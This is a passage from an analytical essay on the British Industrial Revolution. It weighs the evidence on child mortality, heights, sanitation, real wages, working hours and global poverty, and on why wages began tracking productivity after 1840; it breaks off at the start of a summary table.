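The gap between town and countryside was widest for small children. In the rural districts around Morchard Bishop in Devon, 86 of every 1,000 children who reached their first birthday in 1838–44 died before their fifth. The figure was 274 in Manchester and 301 in Liverpool.

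It is harder to say whether the big towns had become deadlier since the 1820s, because no comparable figures exist for them before 1838. Davenport did find a rise in young children's deaths in eight smaller places. On a simple average, deaths between the first and fifth birthdays rose from 76 per 1,000 in the parishes in 1825–37 to 96 per 1,000 in the surrounding districts in 1838–44. Several of these places were rural or slow-growing, which is evidence against blaming industrial growth or bad town government for the rise. Young children also died in greater numbers around the middle of the century in the villages of Sweden and Denmark, and in Stockholm, which was barely growing.

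Davenport mainly suspects scarlet fever, whose bacterium seems to have become more dangerous in the 1830s and milder again from about 1870. In *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends* (2020), Szreter and Mooney replied that the dates do not fit, since the disease had no significant recorded impact until the 1840s and was deadliest after 1850. Davenport answered in *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends* (2021) with new evidence that it was a major killer of children by the late 1830s. She also found no dramatic fall in urban life expectancy, even with her critics' method.

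Scarlet fever probably explains only part of the rise. It caused 7 to 9 per cent of deaths at ages one to four in Manchester, Glasgow and Perth in the 1830s and early 1840s. Even if nobody had died of it before, it would have raised child deaths by about a tenth at most, but they rose by a quarter in the eight smaller places. By the 1860s its national share was nearly 15 per cent, so it could have done more to keep the death rate high than to start the rise.

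Towns were already unhealthy before the mills. In the mid-eighteenth century, 300 to 400 of every 1,000 babies in London died in their first year. Even small market towns such as Banbury and Lowestoft lost 209 to 270 per 1,000 between 1675 and 1749, a range that includes Manchester's 235 in 1838–44. Davenport's *The first stage of the epidemiological transition in British cities*, which compares Manchester with London, describes a "precipitous fall" in urban mortality in the late eighteenth century, when the first cotton mills were opening.

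Industry drew people into towns while towns were still dangerous. Suppose people in the country live for 45 years on average and people in towns for 30. If the towns' share of the population rises from 30 to 50 per cent, average life expectancy falls from 40.5 to 37.5 years, even though neither place has become less healthy. By 1851 more than half of the population of England and Wales lived in settlements of at least 2,500 people. The national average did not fall, which suggests that other things were improving over the long run and that people would have lived longer without the move to the towns. Shorter lives offset some of the gain in wages for the families who moved.

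### Were people getting shorter?

Children who eat badly, fall ill often or work hard grow less, so a generation's average adult height gives some idea of its early health even where nobody kept good records of deaths. Army and prison records from Britain and the United States seem to show that people born in the mid-nineteenth century grew up shorter than those born before them. Average American height appears to have fallen among people born from the 1830s until the 1870s or 1880s, while the economy was growing fast. Economic historians call this the industrialisation puzzle.

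Bodenhorn, Guinnane and Mroz (2017), in *Sample-Selection Biases and the Industrialization Puzzle*, doubt that people became shorter during industrialization. The British and American armies relied on volunteers, and a man's decision to enlist depended on his other job options. Suppose half of all young men are 175 cm tall and half are 165, so that the average is 170. In a slump, both groups enlist at the same rate, and recruits also average 170. Then trade improves, and the taller men, who are healthier and can earn more, mostly find civilian jobs. If only a quarter of recruits are now tall, their average falls to 167.5 cm, even though heights in the population haven't changed. A growing economy can therefore produce the decline in recruits' heights that historians have taken as evidence of its harm.

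In the records of the Royal Navy and the East India Company, Irish recruits were taller than English ones. Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda concluded that this was because tall, healthy men in Ireland had fewer alternatives to enlisting, not because the Irish were better off. Similarly, students at an elite Paris college became shorter in the 1820s and 1830s, while army records covering nearly all young Frenchmen show a slow, steady increase in height.

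Bodenhorn and colleagues then collected 169 sets of height measurements from 101 earlier studies. Some came from countries with conscription, where the army measured almost every young man whether or not he went on to serve. Average height fell by a centimetre or more in at least one decade in only 20 per cent of the conscript samples, compared with more than half of the volunteer samples and 70 per cent of the prison samples. When they averaged 21 North American samples for about 1830 to 1890, weighted by size, they found a fall of roughly 0.2 cm.

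This objection is serious, but it doesn't show that heights held up. The 0.2 cm figure compares only the first and last dates in each sample, so it would miss a dip that had reversed by the end. The conscription records also come from other countries, so they can't show what happened to children in Lancashire. The economist Ariel Zimran tried to correct American military records for which men chose to enlist and still found a decline, although Mroz argues that the correction may fail if several hidden traits affected enlistment. Death rates did rise in New York, Boston and Philadelphia in the second quarter of the century. But French and Swedish conscripts kept getting taller while child mortality in their countries was rising, so more deaths need not mean shorter survivors. The death records are better evidence of a setback than the height records, which support it only weakly.

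### Food, clean water or medicine?

The physician Thomas McKeown gave the classic explanation of why people began to live longer. He examined recorded causes of death in England and Wales from the mid-nineteenth century and found that most of the improvement came from a fall in deaths from airborne diseases, above all tuberculosis. Clean water does little against these diseases, and doctors had no drug for tuberculosis until the 1940s, by which time deaths from it had been falling for decades. McKeown concluded that people must have resisted infection better because higher incomes let them eat better. If he was right, mechanisation contributed a good deal to longer lives, since it helped to raise incomes and make food cheaper.

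McKeown credited better food mainly by ruling out other explanations, and he did not rule out enough of them. Deaths from scarlet fever, an airborne disease, fell by 90 per cent between the 1860s and 1901–10, in crowded and sparsely populated districts alike. That looks more like a change in the bacterium than the effect of better diets. Tuberculosis may not fit his explanation either. AcaWiki's *Mortality in England in the Eighteenth and Nineteenth Centuries* reports Szreter's objection that better nutrition supposedly caused the disease's decline in London between the 1740s and the 1840s, yet real wages there showed no net rise in that time.

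Earlier history also fits poorly with the argument that better food lengthened lives. Between about 1650 and 1750, life expectancy in England fell to its lowest point in five centuries, even though wages were comparatively high. Aristocrats lived no longer than anyone else. In the Max Planck table, children of the British peerage born in 1650–1674 lived only about 30 years on average. These families had plenty to eat, so wealth evidently could not protect them from infection at that time.

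Vaccination is the clearest early success. Smallpox was probably the deadliest disease in eighteenth-century Britain, and vaccination reduced it to a minor cause of death by the mid-nineteenth century, as Davenport, Boulton and Schwarz (2015) describe in *Urban inoculation and the decline of smallpox mortality in eighteenth‐century cities*. The vaccine came from cowpox, an infection of cattle, and was developed without steam power or machinery.

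Szreter and Mooney attribute the improvement in towns mostly to public health work that began in earnest in the late 1860s and 1870s, once local government was willing to pay for it. Urban life expectancy began its lasting rise in the 1870s, which fits their explanation, but scarlet fever was also beginning to wane around then and incomes were growing. Aidt, Davenport and Gray (2023), in *New Perspectives on the Contribution of Sanitary Investments to Mortality Decline*, note that health in English cities improved as spending on water and sewers rose, but that earlier researchers had struggled to measure the investment and to find death rates for the towns alone.

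American cities seem to offer a cleaner test because they began to filter and chlorinate their water at different dates. If deaths fall in each city soon after its filters start working, but not in cities still waiting for theirs, the water is the likely cause. In 2005 the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller used this method on thirteen cities and attributed nearly half of the fall in mortality between 1900 and 1936 to clean water. In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline*, Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees later applied the method to 25 cities from 1900 to 1940. They found that neither water treatment nor the other measures they studied, such as treating sewage and inspecting milk, contributed much to the fall in total or infant deaths. Cutler and Miller continued the argument in a 2022 comment on the study. It would be unwise to rely on their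 original estimate of nearly half, but the new results do not show that sanitation was useless. A city can filter its water and still have children drinking bad milk in crowded houses, and several measures may work only together.

Medicine mattered most in the twentieth century. The King's Fund attributes longer lives to childhood immunisation, universal health care, less smoking, and better treatment of heart disease and cancer. This fits the late gains among older people, who mostly die of such diseases.

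### How much of the gain came from mechanisation?

In 1975 the American demographer Samuel Preston compared countries' life expectancy with their income per head at several dates, to separate the effect of income from that of other causes. At each date people in richer countries lived longer, with the largest differences among the poorest countries. But a country in the 1960s had a longer life expectancy than one with the same real income in the 1930s, so rising income could not explain the whole gain. Preston estimated that it accounted for only 10 to 25 per cent of the increase in world life expectancy between those decades. The rest came from things such as vaccines, insecticides and knowledge of how diseases spread, which poor countries could adopt without first becoming rich.

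Preston's estimate probably understates what industry contributed. Poor countries could import vaccines and drugs because richer ones had paid for the laboratories and built the factories to make them in bulk. His figure also concerns the middle of the twentieth century, when poor countries could use knowledge that Victorian Britain had to discover for itself, such as the fact that sewage spread cholera.

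In Britain, the effect of mechanisation on health changed over time. It accounts for hardly any of the improvement before 1820, when smallpox vaccination and changes in how mothers fed their infants seem to have played large parts. From then until 1870 it probably shortened lives on balance, by concentrating people in towns that were not fit for them. After 1870 it helped directly by providing, among other things, the pumps and iron pipes that brought clean water into those towns. Its larger contribution was indirect, through the wealth that paid for waterworks, better food and housing, and later for hospitals and research. I doubt anyone can put a percentage on mechanisation's contribution, since that wealth improved health only once people knew what to spend it on and were willing to spend it.

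Life expectancy in Manchester rose slowly relative to the length of a working life. It reached 36 years in the 1890s, still below the national figure for 1841.

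## How much have material living standards risen since 1800?

The wealth that eventually paid for Manchester's waterworks also let its people buy more. Real hourly pay in Britain may now be close to 15 times its 1800 level. The common claim that real wages are 15 to 20 times what they were in 1800 seems too high for weekly pay.

Real wages in the United Kingdom rose a little over sixfold between 1860 and 2004, as money wages rose about 500-fold and prices about 80-fold (Castle and Hendry, 2009, *The Long-Run Determinants of UK Wages, 1860-2004*). The series that Crafts used shows real wages rising 42 per cent between 1800 and 1860. Charles Feinstein's estimate, reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, is lower. After allowing for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of town life, he found that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 per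 cent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

Multiplying the increases for 1800–1860 and 1860–2004 gives a seven- to tenfold rise in wages from 1800 to 2004. For a fifteenfold rise, wages would have had to grow about two and a half times between 1800 and 1860, and no estimate comes near that. The years since 2004 add little. Soft Machines' *The end of wage growth in the UK* extends the series to early 2025 and finds that real weekly pay has been flat for about fifteen years.

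Such totals usually come from *A Millennium of Macroeconomic Data for the UK*, a Bank of England dataset compiled by Thomas and Dimsdale. Its wage series joins estimates that cover successive periods. Our World in Data's *Real Average Weekly Wages* (2017) lists four academic studies and two official series for pay, and eight sources for prices. Errors multiply when estimates are joined this way, so if three of them each overstate growth by 10 per cent, the total is a third too high.

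Allen (2021), in *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, finds that American real wages also rose along with output per worker from about 1867 to 1973. The size of the rise is uncertain there too. Manufacturing workers' real hourly earnings grew by 8 per cent between 1890 and 1914 according to one estimate, and by 39 per cent according to another.

### What an hour's work would buy

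Measuring prices in hours of work avoids the need for a price index. *Average Earnings and Retail Prices, UK, 1209-2010* (Clark 2011) gives an average wage of 45 pence a day for English men in 1866, and about 26 pence for farm labourers. The table combines these wages with Clark's prices for the 1860s and assumes a ten-hour day. The last column shows what each item would cost now if the average man still had to work as long for it as in the 1860s, at an assumed wage of £15 an hour.

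| | Price in the 1860s | Average man | Farm labourer | Equivalent at £15 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three yards of cotton, for a shirt | 50d | 11 hours | 20 hours | £170 |
| Pair of shoes | 80d | 18 hours | 31 hours | £270 |
| Book | 149d | 33 hours | 58 hours | £500 |
| Suit of clothes | 574d | 128 hours | 223 hours | £1,900 |

Cotton was unusually expensive in that decade because the American Civil War had cut off supplies. The cloth for a shirt had cost about a third less in the 1850s. Even so, buying that cloth today takes less than eleven hours of work.

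Cheaper cloth benefited some workers much later than others. Cotton cost 39 pence a yard in the first decade of the nineteenth century and 22 pence in the 1820s. At the wages Acemoglu and Johnson report, the cloth for a shirt cost a factory worker nearly a week's pay in 1806 and about half a week's pay in 1820. For a hand-loom weaver, the cost rose from half a week's pay to two-thirds over the same period, because his wages fell faster than the price of the cloth he wove.

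The price of artificial light has fallen more than that of almost anything else. Lamp oil cost 98 pence a gallon in the 1860s. If it burned about as efficiently as a good candle, a gallon would have fuelled a lamp as bright as ten candles for about fifty hours. To buy four hours of that light, the average man had to work an hour and three-quarters, and a farm labourer three hours. A modern 10-watt bulb is about as bright as eighty candles. With electricity at 25 pence a unit, running it for four hours costs a penny, which someone paid £15 an hour earns in less than three seconds. The working time needed to buy the same quantity of light has fallen by a factor of about 20,000.

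### Why price indices miss new goods

The economist William Nordhaus used light to test how well official statistics measure long-run gains, because people have always wanted the same thing from a lamp, however it works. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality* (1996), he estimated the price of light itself and compared it with a traditional index based on the prices of goods such as candles and fuel. He found that since about 1800 the traditional index had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600.

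The error arises when people switch from one product to another. Suppose candles cost a shilling for a given amount of light, and gas then goes on sale at threepence for the same amount. A statistician who starts recording gas prices at that point sees candles steady at a shilling and gas steady at threepence, and concludes that the price of light has not changed, even though a household that switched pays a quarter of what it did. If electricity later provides the same light for a quarter of the price of gas, light costs a sixteenth of its original price and the index still has not changed.

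In Clark's data, the price of lamp oil fell by 9 per cent between the 1810s and the 1860s, while the price of coal gas fell by 72 per cent.

How much this matters for wages depends on how much people spend on the goods concerned. Clark's index for the years before 1870 multiplies prices together, each raised to the power of its share of spending:

*P* = *P*₁^*b*₁ × *P*₂^*b*₂ × …, where the shares *b* add up to 1.

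If light takes 1 per cent of spending and the price index overstates its price by a factor of 1,000, the whole index is too high by a factor of 1,000^0.01, or 1.07, and real wages have risen 7 per cent more than the statistics show. If goods that take 10 per cent of spending were all mismeasured as badly, the factor would be 1,000^0.1, or about 2, and a measured sevenfold rise in real wages would really be fourteenfold.

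Few goods can have improved as much as light, and bread certainly hasn't. But Nordhaus points out that most of what people now consume includes things that nobody made in 1800. A price index has no 1800 price for an antibiotic or a telephone, because nobody could buy one at any wage. This omission makes the recorded rise in living standards too small, probably by a good deal, though nobody has measured the bias for consumption as a whole nearly as carefully as Nordhaus measured it for light.

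Other errors overstate the rise in living standards, because some spending replaces things that people once got for free or made for themselves. A villager who had gathered firewood on the common had to buy coal after moving to a town, and a family that pays for childcare is buying what a grandmother used to provide unpaid. Both purchases count as extra consumption. These errors probably do not outweigh the benefits of electric light, refrigeration and modern medicine.

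### Working hours

Higher yearly pay is worth less if people work longer for it. According to studies summarised in Gilmore's *The working week in manufacturing since 1820*, British town workers worked perhaps 150 to 200 days a year before the Industrial Revolution and more than 300 during it. One of these studies, by Hans-Joachim Voth, used witnesses' court testimony about their movements to work out when people were at work.

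Clark thinks the number of days worked per year changed much less. Like Humphries and Weisdorf, he divided yearly pay by daily pay, but he got 257 days for farm workers in the late sixteenth century and 280 to 311 in the 1870s. Medieval builders hired for a "week" received almost exactly six days' wages. Voth reads the accounts of Exeter Cathedral as evidence that medieval men worked few days a year, but Clark objects that the men may have worked elsewhere on other days. He says the same reasoning, applied to the records of his own house renovation, would suggest that modern builders work fewer than 100 days a year.

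Clark's samples of workers are small, and a standard six-day week does not show how many weeks a man worked. A longer working year seems likely, but the increase could be anything from a tenth to a half or more, so the early gains in yearly earnings are equally uncertain.

The fall in hours after 1870 is much better documented. Huberman and Minns (2005), in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, give these yearly hours per worker:

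| | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,653 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,878 |

British working hours fell by 40 per cent in all. More than a third of that fall came between 1913 and 1929, when the full-time week shrank from 56 hours to 47 as the eight-hour day spread through the industrial countries after the First World War. Workers also got more holiday. British workers had 14 days a year in 1870 and about 32 in 2000, while Americans went from 4 to 20.

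People choosing to work less as they grew richer would explain only part of the fall in working hours. Among workers in the late nineteenth century, Huberman and Minns found that 10 per cent higher pay went with a working week about 1 per cent shorter. At that rate, a sixfold rise in pay would shorten the week by 17 per cent, but the week of full-time British men fell by 26 per cent between 1870 and 2000. This comparison applies the estimate far beyond the data behind it, but the timing also suggests that higher pay was not the only cause. Hours fell in steps, often after unions or governments had pressed for shorter hours, and Gilmore finds that the manufacturing week in rich countries has stayed close to 40 hours since 1945, even as those countries grew richer.

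The claim about wages partly holds once shorter working hours are taken into account. If Castle and Hendry's figures are for weekly or yearly earnings, as seems likely, hourly pay rose about tenfold after 1860. From 1800, the rise would be between 12-fold and 16-fold.

### The rest of the world

In *Ideas and Institutions*, Haldane (2018), then chief economist of the Bank of England, said that world income per head hardly grew before 1750 and has since grown by about 1.5 per cent a year. Rounding matters over so long a period, because growth of 1.5 per cent a year from 1750 to 2018 would have multiplied income by 54, while growth of 1 per cent would have multiplied it by 14. The Maddison Project, a database of historical national incomes, puts world income per head at about $1,100 in 1820 and $15,000 in 2018, in 2011 dollars. That is a nearly fourteenfold rise, or 1.3 per cent a year.

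In *Global extreme poverty*, the economic historian Michail Moatsos (2021) estimated that in 1820 about three-quarters of the world's people could not afford a minimal diet, some heating and a small place to live. By 2018 the share had fallen to about a tenth. Because the population had grown more than sevenfold, the number of people in extreme poverty was still close to its 1820 level, at somewhat under 800 million.

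Dylan Sullivan and Jason Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, dispute the use of 1820 as a starting point. They argue that it comes after three centuries of conquest, enslavement and enclosure, and that poverty in that year is no evidence of how people had lived before. They compared labourers' wages with the cost of basic goods in several regions from the sixteenth century onward, and looked at heights and death rates. In their account, most people could normally meet their basic needs, and extreme poverty spread when colonial rule or the loss of land disrupted their lives. They find that lasting improvement began only in the late nineteenth century in Europe and the twentieth elsewhere, and they credit labour, socialist and anti-colonial movements with much of it.

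The dispute is partly about income that never passed through a market. Hickel had earlier objected that historical income figures leave out what peasants got from their own plots and from common land, so a family driven off the land into wage work could look richer while eating less. Joe Hasell and Max Roser of Our World in Data replied in 2019 that the estimates try to include food that families grew for themselves. That answers the objection in principle, but for most of the world in 1820 the amount of such food is a guess based on very sparse records.

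Sullivan and Hickel's own evidence is no more reliable. Their wage data mostly cover unskilled men in towns, although most people farmed. Converting a daily wage into annual income also requires an assumption about days worked, which is uncertain even for England. Their height data have the same selection problems that Bodenhorn and colleagues found in army records. Their strongest point concerns when and where poverty changed. Any account of how mechanisation affected poverty should include the Indian spinners who lost their living to British yarn, and a trend line from 1820 to 2018 does not show their losses. Both sides find a large fall in poverty since the middle of the twentieth century, and that fall does not depend on the early baseline.

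### What the averages leave out

An average wage can rise because the mix of jobs has changed. Clark found that average British earnings rose nearly 20 per cent more than builders' wages between the 1860s and the 1960s, probably, he thinks, because more people had become teachers, accountants and managers. Labourers' grandchildren who got those jobs gained from this change, but the rate of pay for labouring did not rise with it. The 1860s average of 45 pence a day for men was also well above what many people earned. Including women and children lowers the average to 32 pence, and farm labourers earned less than that.

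Wage and hours figures leave out unpaid work. In 1870 a married man who worked average British hours did 2,755 hours of paid work a year. A couple who both worked average hours in 2000 did 3,306 between them. If the man's wife earned nothing, the couple in 2000 did more paid work than the couple in 1870, although hours per worker had fallen by 40 per cent. Many Victorian wives did earn, often without the census recording it, and all of them did housework, which took far longer without piped water or a washing machine. In 1972 Nordhaus and James Tobin built a measure that adds the value of leisure and unpaid work to national income. The economist Paul Ormerod reports that it makes people look better off than the ordinary figures do.

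None of these totals shows how much of the gain came from machines. Haldane gives much of the credit to institutions such as parliaments, courts, schools and central banks. He relies on work by Stephen Broadberry and John Wallis, who separated the years when Britain's economy grew from the years when it shrank. Between 1300 and 1700, the economy grew by an average of 5.3 per cent in good years and shrank by 5.4 per cent in bad ones. Good and bad years were about equally common, so they cancelled out. Since 1750, growth in good years has been slower, at 3.2 per cent, but bad years have become rarer and milder. Haldane concludes that societies became rich mainly because they learned to avoid deep recessions.

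The figures fit his account, but they also fit a shift from farming to industry. In a farming country, much of the growth in a good year only makes up for the last bad harvest. As work moves from fields to factories, bad harvests cause fewer slumps, whatever the country's courts and parliaments are like. Avoiding slumps also cannot explain why an hour's work now earns at least ten times as much as in 1800. People do not work ten times harder, so most of the increase must come from better methods, notably machines and the energy to drive them. Institutions probably mattered more for whether workers received the gains as pay and time off.

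## Why did wages rise with productivity after 1840?

Between 1840 and 1900, British output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent, according to figures Allen published in 2009. Wages had lagged behind output in the decades before 1840. In his later study of Britain and America, Allen finds that British wages and output per worker kept growing together until about 1960. American earnings grew as fast as output from 1869 to about 1950, then slightly more slowly than output until the 1970s.

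The change was fairly gradual. On Allen's figures, wages grew by 0.86 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860, while output per worker grew by 1.12 per cent, though most of the shortfall came early in that period. From 1860 to 1900, wages grew by 1.61 per cent a year and output per worker by 1.03 per cent, for total increases of 89 and 51 per cent.

Wages catch up sooner in Crafts's series. Real wages rose 17 per cent between 1840 and 1850 while output per worker rose 7 per cent, which cut the gap between them from 13 per cent to less than 4. Trade was bad around 1840, so some of this rise was recovery from a slump. Even so, whatever caused the turn must have begun by the 1840s. Later developments can explain only why wages kept rising, or why they rose faster than output after 1860.

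### Capital catches up

Allen argued in 2009 that a shortage of capital had held wages down, and that they rose once owners had reinvested enough of their profits to equip workers for the new methods. The timing fits well. Allen's figures imply that capital per worker grew by about 0.4 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830 and by 1.1 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860. Crafts's figures imply a bigger change, from 0.4 to 1.6 per cent. Both men rely on Charles Feinstein's estimates of the capital stock, so their figures are not independent evidence, but none of the other proposed causes changed so clearly at the right time.

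It is much less certain whether capital had been getting scarcer. Allen estimates that the rate of profit doubled between 1800 and 1840, while Crafts estimates that it rose only from 15.3 per cent to 15.9 per cent. If Crafts is right, capital was no scarcer in 1840 than in 1800, and something else must have held wages back. Allen and Crafts both calculate profits as what is left of national income after wages and rent, so any error in the wage or rent figures carries over into the profit figures.

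The steady reinvestment of profits supplied only part of the new capital. Allen thinks railway building is probably why investment in the 1840s was higher than his model predicts. The railway boom was partly a speculative mania in which many shareholders lost money, so investors' bad judgement may have contributed to workers' gains.

### The end of the hand trades

Allen has since moved away from the kind of model he used in 2009. In his later account, average pay stayed flat because rising pay in factories was offset by falling pay in the hand trades. The average rose only once factories had replaced those trades.

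Suppose half of all workers are in factories and half in hand trades, and everyone earns 20 shillings a week. Factory pay then rises to 30 shillings and hand workers' pay falls to 10, so the average is still 20. A generation later, the hand trades have gone and everyone works in a factory for 30 shillings. The average has risen by half, although factory pay has not changed over that generation.

Lace-making followed this pattern. At the start of the nineteenth century, thousands of women made lace at home on pillows, at about five meshes a minute, and plain net cost 100 shillings a square yard. By the 1850s, steam-powered machines made 40,000 meshes a minute and the price had fallen to sixpence. The men who ran the machines had a union and earned high wages, but the women who used to make lace were no longer in the trade.

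The dates fit cotton weaving, where the number of hand-loom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. They fit stocking-knitting less well, because steam-powered factories spread there only after about 1850. The weavers were also too few to explain the whole pause. They made up about 10 per cent of the male workforce in 1820, so halving their pay would have lowered men's average pay by only about 5 per cent. Allen's account therefore holds only if many other trades had similar losses. It also explains only why average pay stopped being held down, not why factory pay kept rising for another century.

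### New work and new customers

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages began to rise with productivity because of new tasks. Railways and heavy industry created kinds of work that had not existed before, and manufacturers began to hire more designers, repairers and clerks. American methods based on standard parts also made unskilled workers more productive. By Acemoglu and Johnson's own dating, however, new tasks were not central to industry before the 1830s and did not become widespread until after about 1850, which is slightly late to explain a change around 1840.

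The new industries were also small at first. Those that Marx counted in 1861 employed only about one worker in 85. His count leaves out most office and shop work, which was already growing before 1850. That growth supports Acemoglu and Johnson's argument, but they do not estimate how much of the rise in wages came from new tasks.

The evidence for the twentieth century is stronger. Between 1911 and 1971, the British textile, clothing and footwear industries lost almost 1.4 million jobs, while vehicles, electrical engineering and chemicals together added nearly 1.7 million. Allen thinks new products were essential, because people would soon have had all they wanted of the goods available in 1850.

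Before the First World War, Britain could put this problem off by selling its old products to more of the world. In 1907 the cotton industry's net exports were 72 per cent of its output. British manufacturers had privileged access to many of their markets. Treaties kept tariffs on British goods low in China, Japan and the Ottoman Empire, usually at 5 per cent or less, and Lancashire producers blocked taxes that would have favoured India's cotton industry. Hand spinners and weavers overseas had therefore lost some of the work that kept British wages rising.

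American manufacturers had a huge and growing home market. Between 1879 and 1914 the average American ironworks increased its annual output from 5,552 tons to 81,363, while its workforce grew from 122 to 183, so each worker produced almost ten times as much. Mass production also eliminated much skilled work. At Henry Ford's Highland Park factory, which opened in 1910, purpose-built machines with pre-set guides let immigrants with no experience replace skilled machinists. Yet by 1940 unskilled and semi-skilled American factory workers earned 25 to 50 per cent more than skilled workers in Britain, because sales had grown so fast that manufacturers still had to compete for workers.

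### Unions, votes and the law

Acemoglu and Johnson think that workers needed both new tasks and the power to claim a share of what they produced. For a long time they had little such power. Fewer than one British man in ten could vote before 1832, and a worker who quit before his contract ended could go to prison.

Under the Master and Servant Act of 1823, a magistrate could sentence a worker to three months' hard labour for breaking a contract, while an employer who broke one faced only a civil claim. Naidu and Yuchtman (2011), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, found more than 10,000 prosecutions a year in England and Wales between 1858 and 1875. Most of the cases they examined were against workers who had left before their contracts ended. Usually the magistrate threatened prison and the worker went back. Prosecutions rose when the textile, iron and coal industries were doing well, which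 was when workers could have found better pay elsewhere.

Many working men in the towns gained the vote in 1867, and the unions then campaigned against the Master and Servant law. At the 1874 election, candidates of both parties promised to repeal it, and a Conservative government did so the next year. Naidu and Yuchtman compared wages before and after repeal in counties with many prosecutions and counties with few. Wages rose by roughly an extra 1 to 1.5 per cent where prosecutions had been about 70 per cent more common.

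This is good evidence that political rights raised pay, but the effect is small. The estimate may understate what the reforms achieved, because a comparison between counties misses any gain that all of them shared. But not all of the extra pay was a net gain to workers. Naidu and Yuchtman argue that many had accepted lower wages in return for being kept on in a slump, and that repeal made such bargains harder to sustain.

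The legal reforms that protected unions came too late to explain wage growth in the 1840s. Parliament permitted peaceful picketing in 1859. According to *Labour under the law* (Smith, 2015), it declared in 1871 that unions were not unlawful merely because they restrained trade, and in 1875 it protected them from prosecution for criminal conspiracy. Workers formed unions and went on strike before then, but they risked harsh punishment. The reforms could have contributed to the rapid wage growth after 1860.

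Factory laws may have raised adult pay by making cheap labour scarcer, but they covered too few workers to have much effect on the national average. An Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, and one of 1847 limited women and teenagers in the mills to ten hours a day. The laws mainly improved working conditions. Acemoglu and Johnson note that in the second half of the nineteenth century factories no longer employed very young children or kept people at work for such long hours.

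In America, average earnings kept up with output for six decades before most factory workers had a union. Organisers recruited unskilled workers in large numbers only in the 1930s, with the help of new labour laws. Congress had restricted immigration in 1921, which ended the supply of European farm workers that had held down unskilled pay. The gap between skilled and unskilled wages narrowed sharply in the 1930s and 1940s. Politics therefore seems to have affected the distribution of earnings among workers more than whether average earnings kept up with output.

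### Schooling

Schooling cannot explain this change either. Allen found little increase in literacy or school attendance during the industrial revolution, and the relative pay of different occupations held steady, which suggests that employers were not competing for educated workers. England made school compulsory only in 1880. Both before and long after that, most skilled workers learned through apprenticeships of about five years, after which their pay at least doubled. Unions monitored apprenticeships to make sure employers trained the boys rather than just using them as cheap labour.

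The case for schooling is stronger in twentieth-century America. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argue that technology kept raising the demand for educated workers, and that high schools spread fast enough to meet it, narrowing the gap in pay. Their evidence is that factory workers with more schooling earned more. Allen doubts that schooling made them more productive, because the new machines removed the need for the geometry craftsmen had used to lay out their work. He suggests that high schools may mainly have taught people to follow instructions. His objection is reasonable for the assembly line, but it does not apply to the offices that grew alongside it. Whether or not he is right, Goldin and Katz's argument explains differences in pay between workers better than it explains why average pay rose.

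### Population and food

Workforce growth did not slow, so less competition for jobs does not explain the rise in wages. Crafts puts it at 1.3 per cent a year in both 1800–1830 and 1830–1860, and population growth did not slow after 1860 either. The birth rate began its long fall only in the 1870s.

Wages probably began to rise with productivity because the economy had become better able to absorb extra people. Emigration may also have helped, since the population would have grown even faster if millions of people had not left for North America and Australasia. But emigration only kept population growth at its old rate, so it cannot explain the change in wages.

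The gap between wages and productivity closed in the 1840s because labour's share of income rose from 59 to 65 per cent, though it had fallen back to 60 by 1860. Parliament's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 could have raised real wages by making food cheaper, even if employers paid no more. But in Crafts's figures, wages rose by about the same amount in the 1840s whether he adjusts them for the prices workers paid or for the prices of everything Britain produced, so workers' purchases had not become cheaper relative to the country's output.

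Large amounts of cheap American grain arrived only after 1870, once railways and steamships could carry it. This is a plausible reason why wages outpaced output late in the century. Allen thinks it was secondary, because his model produces rising wages without it. But his model has only one good, so bread can't become cheaper relative to anything else. The model also fits the figures less well after 1860, when trade and emigration mattered more. Cheap grain probably mattered more than Allen thinks, although some of the benefit came at the expense of British farmers and landlords.

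### Leaving the farm

American farming is the largest case of people leaving a mechanised industry while wages rose. It employed 53 per cent of the country's workers in 1869 and now employs fewer than 2 per cent, a fall that took about 130 years, or roughly five generations.

For the first two generations, hardly anyone, on balance, had to leave farming, because the population grew so fast that the number of farm workers rose even as farming's share of the population shrank. That number peaked at nearly 12 million around 1910. It was still above 7 million in 1950, and retirement alone could have accounted for the decline. It then halved in twenty years, about as fast as it would have fallen through retirement alone if farms had hired nobody. Some young people did still take up farming, so many older workers must have left before retirement.

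Better pay drew people away from farming. In 1869, farming employed 53 per cent of workers but produced 22 per cent of national output, while manufacturing employed 19 per cent and produced 15 per cent. The average factory worker therefore produced nearly twice as much by value as the average farm worker. Each person who left farming for a factory job of average productivity raised national output, and with it the pay that employers could offer.

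Manufacturing's share of employment rose only from 19 per cent to a peak of 24 per cent in the early 1950s, by which time farming's share had fallen by about forty points. Allen's statement that the growth of manufacturing matched the decline of farming may be true of output, but it isn't true of jobs. Most of the shift must have been into other work, such as building, transport, shops, offices and schools. Britain's smaller shift out of farming shows a similar mix. Between 1911 and 1971 farming, forestry and fishing lost about 860,000 jobs, while manufacturing gained 2.4 million and education and health gained 2.2 million.

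Farmers who stayed could take over the land of neighbours who left, and machines let one family work much more of it. Their incomes still lagged behind those of townspeople for decades. From 1933 the federal government supported crop prices to help them. Tenants and labourers had no land to expand. In the South, government payments for growing less cotton encouraged landowners to evict tenants, and after the Second World War mechanical cotton pickers replaced much of the remaining hand labour. Many of these workers were Black. Northern factories had begun to hire Black southerners in larger numbers after immigration from Europe fell, so their escape from farm poverty depended partly on a law restricting immigration.

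Government also contributed a great deal to farm technology. In 1862 Congress created the Department of Agriculture and began to fund agricultural colleges, and from 1887 it added research stations in every state. University and government scientists did the early work on hybrid maize before seed companies began to sell it.

### Which causes came with the technology?

| Cause | When it took hold in Britain | Early enough for the 1840s? | What it needed besides technology |
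|---|---|---|---|
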